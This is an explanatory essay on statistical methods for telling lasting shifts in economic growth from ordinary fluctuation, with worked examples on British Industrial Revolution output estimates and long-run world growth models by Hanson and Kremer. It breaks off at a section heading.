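# Judging whether a doubling of economic growth is a regime change or ordinary fluctuation

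## Growth rates, trends and the range of past variation

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Its rate falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, and statistical offices later revise the figures. Occasionally a change in the rate lasts. Economic historians and econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have long tried to distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. Economists have debated this question for Britain's Industrial Revolution, the American computer boom of the 1990s and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

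Doubling an economy's growth rate has large long-run effects because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 1.5 percent a year takes about 47 years to double in size, while one that grows by 3 percent takes about 23. After 50 years, the slower economy is 2.1 times its original size and the faster one 4.4 times. But the difference in any single year is only 1.5 percentage points, and growth in ordinary years often varies by that much, so evidence of a doubling accumulates slowly.

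### Measuring growth

Economists usually compute growth from logarithms. If $Y_t$ is output in year $t$, growth in that year is

$$g_t=\ln Y_t-\ln Y_{t-1}$$

For small changes this is almost the ordinary percentage change (a 3 percent rise comes out as 2.96). Its advantage is that yearly rates can be added to give growth over a longer period. Average growth over a decade is the logarithm of output at the end minus the logarithm at the start, divided by ten, so it depends only on the two end points. A period that starts at the bottom of a recession and ends in a boom will show fast average growth whatever the trend.

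On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. On an ordinary chart, the same growth appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper, so readers can easily think growth has recently accelerated when the rate has not changed.

The choice of growth measure also matters. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use, can grow faster just because the population does. GDP per person removes that effect but still rises when more people take jobs or work longer hours. Labour productivity also removes the effect of hours worked. The handbook of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines it as the ratio of real (inflation-adjusted) output to hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital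 combined, where capital means things such as machines, buildings and software. TFP growth is the part of output growth that the measured inputs don't explain. It includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics connects the two productivity measures with an approximate identity:

$$\text{labour productivity growth}\approx \text{TFP growth}+\omega_K\,(\text{growth of capital per hour})+\omega_L\,(\text{growth of labour composition})$$

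Here $\omega_K$ and $\omega_L$ are the shares of capital and labour in costs, and labour composition stands for the skills and experience of the workforce. Suppose capital's share is one third and capital per hour, previously flat, starts growing by 4.5 percent a year. This adds 1.5 points to labour productivity growth, raising it from 1.5 to 3 percent with TFP growth unchanged. Such a doubling may last only as long as the investment boom behind it, which is one reason to look at both labour productivity and TFP growth.

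### Trends, shifts and shocks that fade or persist

Trend growth is the underlying average rate around which measured growth moves. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the data. Fluctuation is the movement of measured growth around an unchanged trend, whether from business cycles, one-off events or measurement errors. A regime change is a lasting change in trend growth.

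A level shift falls between ordinary fluctuation and a regime change. Suppose a reform raises output by 6 percent over four years and has no other effect. Growth runs 1.5 percentage points faster for those four years, then returns to its old rate. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves up and then continues parallel to its old path. In a growth shift, the slope changes and stays changed. During the four years, an observer cannot tell from output data alone which of the two is under way.

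The American productivity slowdown was a shift in the opposite direction from a doubling of growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper of Australia's central bank, estimates that there was a single break, most likely in the early 1970s, when underlying growth fell from about 0.6 to 0.3 percent a quarter, or roughly 2.4 to 1.2 percent a year. A change of 0.3 percentage points is small compared with the usual quarterly noise. The paper estimates that households and firms did not adjust their beliefs about growth until the early-to-mid 2000s.

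How to read a fast spell also depends on what happens to shocks after they hit. In one model, output has a fixed trend line and always tends back towards it:

$$\ln Y_t=a+g\,t+u_t$$

where $g$ is trend growth and $u_t$ is a deviation that dies away. In the other, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

$$\ln Y_t=\ln Y_{t-1}+g+e_t$$

The second series has a unit root. If a recession lowers output by 5 percent, output on average stays 5 percent below its earlier path permanently. In the first model, output returns to that path, so growth must exceed $g$ for some years after every recession. If $g$ is 1.5 percent, 3 percent growth during a recovery may only reflect that return.

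A fast decade is also much stronger evidence of a new trend under the fixed-trend model than under the unit-root model. With a unit root and independent shocks, the variability of average growth falls with the square root of the period's length, so ten-year averages vary about a third as much as single years do. With independent deviations from a fixed trend line, they vary only a tenth as much, because each overshoot soon reverses.

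It is hard to tell which setting applies, because a series that returns to a trend line with one or two bends looks very much like a series with a unit root. Bendavid, Lumsdaine and Papell, in *The Unit Root Hypothesis in Long-Term Output*, studied long-run output in 16 countries and allowed for two breaks in each trend. They found two breaks in three-quarters of the data and rejected the unit root in 50 percent more cases than models with one break do. Most of the breaks came with a change in the level of output. The result of a unit root test therefore depends on which breaks the researcher allows, and the usual tests for breaks depend on whether shocks fade. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends among the field's three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

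### Three verdicts on a doubling

Suppose growth has run at 1.5 percent and now runs at 3. This could be a fluctuation, with the trend still at 1.5 percent and the recent figures reflecting a recovery, a level shift or luck. The trend could also have shifted to a rate the economy has had before, perhaps a generation ago. Or it could have shifted to a rate outside the historical range, which runs from the lowest to the highest growth rate in the series over periods of the same length.

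The second and third verdicts both describe a regime change, but they require different evidence. To show that the trend has moved, an economist compares the new period with the one just before it. To show that the rate is new, the economist must compare it with the whole historical record, and the claim is harder to sustain when that record is longer. Growth can reach a new high while the trend stays the same, for instance in the rebound after a war, and the trend can also shift without growth reaching a new high.

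### How often a record should occur by chance

The simplest test of novelty uses nothing except ranking. Take $n$ past periods and the next one, and suppose that they are exchangeable. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, define this to mean that the joint probability distribution stays the same under any reordering of the values. Then each of the $n+1$ periods is equally likely to be the highest, and

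$$P(\text{next is a record high})=\frac{1}{n+1},\qquad P(\text{next is outside the range})=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, illustrates the argument with sticks. In a shuffled row of $n+1$ sticks of different lengths, the last one is the longest with probability $1/(n+1)$. The same probability applies whether growth follows a bell curve or a distribution with much fatter tails, as long as there are no exact ties.

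With 15 past decades, the chance that the next decade sets a record high is 1 in 16, about 6 percent, and the chance that it falls outside the past range in either direction is 12.5 percent. A record decade is therefore only mildly surprising. Summing the chances of a record high over 16 decades gives an expected 3.4 record highs in a series with no change of trend, counting the first decade as a record. The chance of a record high falls to 5 percent with 19 past decades, but the chance of a record in either direction falls to 5 percent only with 39, or nearly four centuries of data. This ranking rule also treats a decade at twice the old maximum the same as one that barely exceeds it. Taking the margin into account requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution, which the ranking rule avoids.

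The rule's weak point is its assumption of exchangeability. Output levels aren't exchangeable, since nearly every year is a record in a growing economy, so the rule is applied to growth rates instead. But growth rates can drift too. Wergen gives an exact formula for the probability of a record under steady drift for one convenient distribution, the Gumbel (a lopsided bell curve). Under this formula, an upward drift of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade raises the chance of a record in the sixteenth decade from 6 to about 14 percent. With such a drift, a record would be poor evidence that anything new had happened in that decade.

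Serial correlation, the tendency of fast years to follow fast years, also raises the chance of a record. In the extreme case, the growth rate follows a random walk, with each value equal to the last plus a random step. Wergen (2013), in *Modeling record-breaking stock prices*, reports that the chance of a record is then about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$. For $n=15$, this is between 14 and 15 percent, more than twice the figure for exchangeable decades. In Wergen's simulations of series with milder correlation, the record rate returns quite quickly to the rate for independent values.

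Stocker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about conformal prediction, a method that builds forecast intervals from the ranking of past errors and rests on the same assumption. Weak dependence does little harm as long as the underlying distribution stays the same, but a changing distribution does serious harm. The distribution of US growth has changed a great deal. Hansen (1992) fitted a simple model to yearly growth of US output per person and estimated an error variance for 1930–1947 nine times as large as for 1948–1987. The Depression and the war widen the historical range so much that a later boom can fall within it and still be far from anything that peacetime conditions had produced.

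The periods must also be of equal length, because growth varies more over short periods than long ones. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the years are independent, the standard deviation of ten-year averages is about 0.5 points. If the trend is 1.5 percent, a single year of 3 percent growth is routine, but a decade averaging 3 percent is about three standard deviations above the trend. Quarterly figures vary even more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports quarterly productivity growth at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace continued for a full year, which multiplies the noise along with the signal.

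Comparing a single quarter's growth with a multi-year average can exaggerate a change in the trend. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. It grew by 2.1 percent over the four quarters to that date, and has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Comparing the quarterly 3.6 percent with the earlier 1.5 percent average suggests that growth has more than doubled, but the average since 2019 is only about 50 percent higher than the earlier one.

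### A worked example: from 1.5 to 3 percent

The ranking rule is for judging whether a growth rate is new. To judge whether the trend has moved, we compare the average growth rates of two periods and allow for the noise in each. Suppose growth averages 1.5 percent for 15 years and then 3 percent, and single years scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both periods.

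If the years are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two averages, meaning the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is

$$SE=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

with $\sigma$ the yearly standard deviation, $n$ the number of years before the change and $m$ the number since. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general version, which lets the variance differ between the two periods. After one fast year the standard error is $1.5\sqrt{1/15+1}$, or about 1.55 points, so a gap of 1.5 points is just what an ordinary good year might bring. By convention economists begin to take a gap seriously when it reaches about twice its standard error, since chance alone produces a ratio that large, in one direction or the other, about 5 percent of the time.

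With serial correlation, a change in average growth takes more years to detect, because a year that partly repeats the last one adds less new information. If growth in neighbouring years has a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation decays geometrically as the gap between years widens, the standard error of average growth rises by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$, which is 1.36 for $\rho=0.3$.

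| Years of 3 percent growth | Gap ÷ standard error, independent years | Gap ÷ standard error, serial correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 1.80 |
| 15 | 2.74 | 2.01 |

If each year's growth is independent of the others, the ratio passes 2 in the sixth year. With modest serial correlation, it takes about 15 years. These waiting times are somewhat optimistic, because the example assumes that measured growth is exactly 3 percent. If 3 percent is the true trend, average measured growth over the first six years will fall below that about half the time, so the test's power (its probability of detecting the change) is only about one half at that point.

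The length of the old period also limits the comparison. As $m$ grows, $1/m$ approaches zero but $1/15$ stays, so with independent years the ratio cannot exceed 3.9 however long the boom continues. A longer baseline would help if the trend was constant throughout it, but that assumes no regime change occurred during the baseline.

Real series can be much noisier than this one. The estimates in Hansen (1992) imply a yearly standard deviation for growth in US output per person of about 2.4 points in 1948–1987 and about 5 points over the whole span 1889–1987. With the first figure, the same doubling after the same 15-year baseline would take about four decades to reach a ratio of 2, even ignoring serial correlation. With the second, the ratio would never reach 2, because it levels off near 1.2. These waiting times show how much depends on $\sigma$, but they do not carry over directly to productivity,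 because output per person is a different series from output per hour.

A ratio above 2 is evidence that the trend is no longer 1.5 percent, but it does not show whether a 3 percent rate is new, so both kinds of regime change remain possible.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

All of these calculations assume that the date of the change was chosen without using the growth figures. In practice, somebody notices that growth has been fast since a certain year and then tests for a change at that year. Any noisy series contains runs of good years, and picking the start of the best-looking run selects for a large gap. The result will therefore exceed the ordinary threshold of 2 by chance more often than it would if the date had been chosen independently.

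Hansen (1992) illustrates this with the oil shock of 1974. People associate the shock with a slowdown in many countries because they saw growth slow afterwards. Anyone who picks 1974 as the break date has therefore already looked at the data, and cannot use conventional theory to test whether the shock had an effect. Researchers can legitimately take the date from an outside event only if they can argue that their choice did not depend on how growth turned out. This is hard to do for a technology, since most inventions are called "revolutionary" after their effects have appeared, and there are usually several plausible starting dates.

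The alternative is to allow for the search in the test itself. Formal break tests calculate a statistic for every candidate date and compare the largest value with a stricter threshold. When only one quantity may change, Hansen (2012) gives a threshold of 12.16 at the 1 percent level. The statistic here is the square of the ratio in the table, so the ratio must reach about 3.5, whereas 2.6 would be enough for a date fixed in advance. In the worked example with independent years, the stricter threshold lengthens the wait from 12 years to about 65.

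Even the stricter threshold can be too lenient. Hansen searched for a break in a forecasting equation for quarterly US GDP from 1960 to 2011 and found one that looked highly significant, with a p-value of 0.008 under the standard large-sample theory. When he used a simulation better suited to samples of that size, the p-value rose to 0.106, leaving little evidence of a break.

The search is also poorly suited to detecting recent booms. Estimates become unreliable when one side of the split has very few observations, so analysts usually exclude candidate dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. In a 60-year series, this rules out break dates in the latest nine years, including the start of a boom that began five years ago. Special tests exist for the end of a sample, but the standard search has little power there.

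## Britain's Industrial Revolution

Between about 1760 and 1860 Britain mechanised cotton spinning, and steam engines and coke-smelted iron came into general use. Economists usually treat this Industrial Revolution as the clearest case of technology moving an economy to a new growth trend. Recent estimates put trend growth in GDP per person at about 0.3 percent a year through the eighteenth century and about 1 percent from the 1820s, both low by modern standards. Economic historians had to reconstruct these figures long afterwards.

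### Reconstructing output

*British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates annual GDP from the quantities people produced, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. For farming, it multiplies the area under each crop by its yield per acre, then subtracts the grain kept for seed or fed to working animals. The yields come from manorial accounts for the Middle Ages, probate inventories (lists of what farmers owned at death) for the early modern period, and farm accounts after that. No such records cover 1492 to 1553, so the paper fills the gap by predicting food demand from prices and wages. For industry, it uses series such as tin and iron output and the number of new book titles. It then weights each sector by its share in the value of output.

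Some of the steadiness of the result comes from assumptions. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) assumes that domestic and personal services grew in line with population, and its housing series moves the same way. By its weights, these activities made up about a sixth of GDP, and their estimated output per person cannot grow. The effect on the total is small, though. If their output per person actually grew by 0.5 percent a year, growth in GDP per person would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher.

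On these estimates, English GDP per person grew by 0.20 percent a year from 1270 to 1700, and British GDP per person grew by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. Growth came in bursts in both periods.

### From take-off to gradual acceleration

In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated a much sharper acceleration. In *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (2019), Harley recalls that he and Nicholas Crafts separately reassessed the evidence around 1980 and both found slower growth. They restated their shared position in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992).

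One error was the excessive weight that W. G. Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial output gave to cotton and iron, the fastest-growing branches. The index used series that covered only 56 percent of industry, and Hoffmann scaled all of them up to represent the whole, which almost doubled the weight of cotton and iron. If the two made up 13 percent of industry and grew by 7 percent a year while everything else grew by 1 percent, industry as a whole would grow by 1.8 percent, but Hoffmann's procedure would give 2.4 percent. Crafts and Harley scaled up only the other industries. Crafts also lowered the estimate of growth in services, because Deane and Cole's method of removing inflation gave an implausibly fast rise in commerce after 1801.

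Broadberry and van Leeuwen's later reconstruction broadly confirms the slower path (all rates are in percent a year):

| Period | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | GDP per person, single end years | GDP per person, ten-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
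| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Growth in GDP per person nearly tripled after 1780, then slowed for three decades, and rose well above its earlier rates only after 1830. How much it slowed depends on the end points. Growth fell by more than half if measured between the single years 1801 and 1830, but by only a quarter if measured between ten-year averages.

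### Why cotton and iron moved the total so little

The growth of a total is approximately the sum of each sector's growth multiplied by its share:

$$g\approx\sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures for 1780–1801, agriculture made up 30.9 percent of GDP and grew 1.11 percent a year, industry made up 31.9 percent and grew 2.18 percent, and services made up 37.2 percent and grew 1.40 percent. Multiplying each sector's share by its growth rate gives 0.34, 0.70 and 0.52 percentage points, which add up to 1.56, very close to the 1.54 in the table.

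Cotton had a weight of only 6.7 percent within industry at the end of the eighteenth century, so it made up about 2 percent of GDP. The next table uses these weights and assumes cotton output grew by a steady 10 percent a year.

| Period | Cotton's share of industry (%) | Industry's share of GDP (%) | Cotton's share of GDP (%) | Contribution to GDP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1801 | 6.7 | 31.9 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
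| 1801–1831 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 1831–1850 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 6.4 | 0.64 |

Cotton's contribution to GDP growth triples even though its own growth rate stays constant. A sudden change in one small industry can therefore appear in GDP as a slow acceleration over half a century.

The same calculation can be applied to productivity growth. *Too Much Revolution* (2000), a lecture chapter by the economic historian Gregory Clark, puts TFP growth at 0.55 percent a year over 1760–1860. Productivity in spinning and weaving grew by 2.5 percent a year and contributed 0.22 percentage points of the total. Iron, steel, steam engines and railways together contributed 0.04 points. Farming productivity grew by only 0.64 percent a year but contributed 0.16 points because the sector was large. Industries employing 64 percent of the workforce had almost no productivity growth.

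### Trend growth over six centuries

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested for changes of trend in the series from the Broadberry team's 2015 book, *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, which they extended to 1913. Their model is a line with bends:

$$\ln y_t=\alpha+\beta t+\sum_i\delta_i\max(0,\,t-T_i)+u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is GDP per person, $T_i$ is the date of the $i$-th bend in the trend, $\delta_i$ is the change in slope at that bend, and $u_t$ is a deviation that fades. Trend growth in any segment is $\beta$ plus the sum of the $\delta_i$ from all earlier bends.

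| Segment | Trend growth of GDP per person (% a year) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663, outside 1348–1352 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

Crafts and Mills chose the bends by eye, starting from the historical narrative, because the available search algorithms did not suit this kind of model. Their intervals are too narrow because they take the dates as given, the same problem Hansen raised about the 1974 oil shock. An earlier study by Greasley, Madsen and Wohar allowed two breaks between 1270 and 2011 and placed them in 1582 and 1853. The choice of dates also affects whether shocks seem to fade. Crafts and Mills reject a unit root in every segment, but cannot reject one for the whole period after 1663 if they leave out the bends at 1707 and 1822.

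Trend growth almost quadrupled in 1822 compared with the century before. But the new rate was only 0.19 points above that of 1663–1707, and the intervals for those two rates overlap. It is also far inside the historical range for growth over short periods. The Black Death of 1348 killed so many people that GDP per person rose by 36 percent in four years, or about 8 percent a year, which Crafts and Mills treat as a level shift.

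The evidence is clearer for total GDP. Crafts and Mills estimate that its trend growth was 0.60 percent a year from 1477 to 1781 and 2.04 percent from 1782, each within 0.04 percentage points. For industrial production, the rate rose from 0.67 to 2.66 percent. When they fitted a smooth trend to total GDP instead, growth stayed well below 1 percent from the sixteenth century through the eighteenth and passed 2 percent in the nineteenth. Trend growth in total output thus reached a new high. It rose four decades earlier than trend growth in output per person because faster population growth at first absorbed most of the extra output.

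### Productivity inferred from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid reconstructed GDP and rely on wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series over such a long period. They start from the demand for labour in an economy with a fixed amount of land:

$$w_t=\phi+a_t-\alpha\,l_t$$

where $w_t$, $a_t$ and $l_t$ are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and $\phi$ is a constant. More workers on the same land produce less each, so wages fall as population rises. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how steeply.

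The Black Death makes it possible to estimate $\alpha$, because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues compare wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s and find $\alpha=0.70$, so a 10 percent fall in the workforce raises wages by roughly 7 percent. With $\alpha$, they can calculate $a_t$ for every decade. England's wages and population in the 1630s were almost the same as in 1300, which implies that productivity had not grown in between. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the old curve predicts for a population of that size.

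The authors then let average productivity growth change twice. They fixed one change at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and let the data choose the date of the other between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600, although the evidence is fairly spread out. Their simple model gives a 60 percent probability that the change came before 1640 and 73 percent that it came before 1680. The results for three versions of the model, in percent per decade with 95 percent intervals, are:

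| Model | Before the first change | From about 1600 to 1810 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 9) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land becoming less important | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

The last row is the authors' preferred version. Before steam power, most energy came from draught animals, human labour and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal removed that limit. The authors estimate that the sensitivity of output to land fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. They infer this partly from land rents, which rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very fast. With land less of a constraint, population growth depressed wages less, so a smaller rise in productivity can explain the wages people earned. The acceleration around 1810 is almost fivefold in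 the simplest model and about two and a half times in the preferred one, where the two intervals overlap. Much of the difference depends on whether we count the escape from land as productivity growth. Because the authors imposed the 1810 date, their results cannot show that growth changed then rather than a few decades earlier or later.

The estimated growth rates also changed between drafts. The abstract quoted in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives 4 percent a decade for 1600–1810. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimate 3 percent up to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770, while the journal version, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), lowers the rate after 1600 to 2 percent. The starting date of 1600 did not change. A rival series by Gregory Clark, built from wages, rents and returns on capital, shows productivity no higher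 in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two series to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's, which created a false drop of 25 log points (about 22 percent) in the 1540s.

### When a contemporary could have known

Nobody in 1800 had a GDP series. People could observe real wages, but these were a misleading guide to growth because they fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 in the series Bouscasse and colleagues use.

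Even with today's annual estimates, a statistician of the time would probably have struggled to detect sustained growth. Crafts and Mills estimated the trend in GDP per person with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which trades off fit to the data against smoothness. The trend growth rate stays more than one standard error above zero only from 1830. That is a weak test, and by the usual standard of two standard errors, the rate is never distinguishable from zero, even in the late nineteenth century. The filter also uses data from after each date, which an observer in 1830 would not have had.

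The model with bends allows a faster verdict. Its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of about 5.5 percent, or roughly 17.6 percent once we count how long they persist. If the observer knew the old trend line exactly and knew that the change came in 1822, the standard error of the new slope after $n$ years would be roughly

$$SE\approx\frac{\sqrt{3}\times 17.6}{n^{3/2}}\ \text{percentage points}$$

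Trend growth rose by 0.76 points. The increase reaches twice its standard error after about 19 years, in 1841, and even then the test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

If shocks never faded, the observer would have to compare average growth rates before and after 1822. With yearly noise of 5.5 points and a baseline of 115 years, the ratio would level off at about 1.5 however long the faster growth lasted. Both calculations probably exaggerate the noise a nineteenth-century observer faced, because they use the average since 1270. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025) find in *British business cycles, 1270-1870* that recessions tended to become smaller after about 1670.

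### A sharp break or a gradual acceleration

The first argument for gradual change is that growth was slowest in the decades of the great inventions. On the Crafts–Harley figures that Clark uses, output per person grew by 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1801, 0.5 percent in 1801–1831 and 0.9 percent in 1831–1861. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, productivity had also been rising for two centuries, so the new machines accelerated growth that had already begun.

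Clark thinks even this overstates the change. He estimates from rents, wages and prices that English farm output rose by only 42 percent between 1700 and the 1860s. Slower farm growth implies that farming was a larger part of the economy at the start. Fast-growing industry therefore gets less weight, and estimated growth in income per person over 1760–1860 falls from 65 to 31 percent. But his figures also imply that farm output per person fell steeply while incomes rose. That is hard to reconcile with household budgets of the time, which show that poor families spent more on food when they earned more. Broadberry and van Leeuwen, working from crop yields and animal numbers, later found that farm output roughly tripled over the same period, which supports Crafts and Harley's figures more than Clark's.

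Evidence for a sharp break comes from industrial and total output, whose trend growth more than tripled around 1782 and stayed high until at least 1913. Greasley and Oxley argued that the period was also distinct because shocks to industrial output became permanent between 1780 and 1851. Crafts and Mills reply that this finding disappears when the trend is allowed to curve, and that the important change is the rise in trend growth.

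The best evidence for a regime change is that output per person and population grew quickly at the same time. Before 1650, English wages had fallen whenever population rose, and most of the earlier growth in GDP per person had come while population was falling. Between 1830 and 1870, Britain's population and GDP per person each grew by about 1.2 percent a year. Coal made this possible on a fixed amount of land. England and Wales obtained four times as much energy from coal in 1850 as in 1800, while energy from all other sources combined rose by about a third.

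## World growth since 10,000 BCE

Economists could compare Britain's growth after 1822 with a century in which the trend had been steady. World output since the end of the last ice age has no such baseline, because its growth rate has kept rising. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled estimates of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, in 1990 dollars. They imply these average growth rates:

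| Period | Growth (% a year) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 | 14,900 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07 | 950 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 130 |
| 1820–1913 | 1.42 | 49 |
| 1913–1970 | 2.81 | 25 |
| 1970–2019 | 3.42 | 20 |

The latest growth rate is more than 700 times the earliest, so the rate has doubled more than nine times. Until about 1800, most economic growth was population growth, and income per person stayed close to subsistence.

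An economist who compared each period only with the one before would repeatedly find a new regime. But there may have been a single regime throughout, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. If so, another doubling of the growth rate would be a continuation of that regime.

### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few modes of growth, each with its own constant rate. In the simplest version, world output is their sum:

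$$Y_t=\sum_i c_i\,2^{t/\tau_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the size of mode $i$ at the starting date and $\tau_i$ is its doubling time. A fast mode raises total growth only once it makes up a large part of output, as with cotton in British GDP.

Hanson prefers a version that combines neighbouring modes $x$ and $y$ as $(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}$. With $a=1$ this is the plain sum, while a larger $a$ makes the switch between modes sharper and an $a$ near zero makes it slower. The May 2000 revision of the paper gives these estimates:

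| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Rise in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 160-fold | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | over 590-fold |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to growth in the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Brain size is not a measure of economic output, so only two of the three jumps are jumps in economic growth.

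The switch to farming was sharp ($a=2.4$), but the switch to industry is so gradual ($a=0.094$) that its midpoint falls in 2020. These estimates imply growth of about 0.5 percent a year in 1700, 2.5 percent in 1900 and 5.5 percent in 2020. On this account, a doubling of growth is a regime change because a new mode is replacing an old one. But growth doubles several times during the switch to industry, so a single doubling may be only one stage of that switch.

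Hanson's preferred model has an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best single accelerating curve. Part of that advantage comes from having eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points. In a harder test, Hanson refitted the models to data ending in 1900. A sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted only 22-fold. The test was not fully blind, because Hanson already knew the twentieth-century data when choosing the form of the models.

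Growth since 2000 has been slower than the preferred model implies. In Roodman's data it averaged 3.5 percent a year in the 2010s. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 to account for better and more varied goods. The same addition would raise growth in the 2010s to about 4.2 percent, still well below the 5.5 percent that the model implies for 2020.

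If the next jump is as large as the earlier ones, world output will double every one to three weeks. In his December 2000 version, Hanson puts the doubling time in days and says the evidence only "weakly" suggests this.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the long acceleration with a single unchanging rule. With land fixed, output is $Y=Ap^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology, $p$ is population and $\alpha$ is less than 1. Income per person is then $Ap^{\alpha-1}$. Following Malthus, population adjusts until income is at a fixed level $\bar y$, so

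$$p=\left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\dot p}{p}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\dot A}{A}$$

where a dot means change per year. The model also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows in proportion to the number of people, $\dot A/A=gp$. Substituting this into the equation above gives

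$$\frac{\dot p}{p}=kp,\qquad k=\frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

In exponential growth the left-hand side would be constant, but here it rises with population. The solution is

$$\frac{1}{p_t}=\frac{1}{p_0}-kt$$

This is hyperbolic growth. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $t=1/(kp_0)$, when population becomes infinite.

Kremer tested the rule on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. When longer periods get more weight, each extra billion people is associated with 0.50 percentage points more population growth a year, and predicted growth is close to zero at a population of zero, as the rule requires. Starting from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, that estimate implies an infinite population around 2026. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. But population growth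 peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. Population cannot grow infinitely fast, so technology eventually advances faster than population grows, and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth falls even though technology is still advancing.

Kremer also tested for a break at the Industrial Revolution, which he dated to 1800. The full sample shows no significant break, but a sample that ends in 1960, and so excludes the later slowdown, can show one.

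Further evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another when rising seas flooded land bridges after the ice age. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The chance of this match occurring at random is 1 in 24. This evidence does not depend on a time series of ancient population, but it covers only four regions, and the model predicts far too low a population density for the Americas.

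### Adding random shocks

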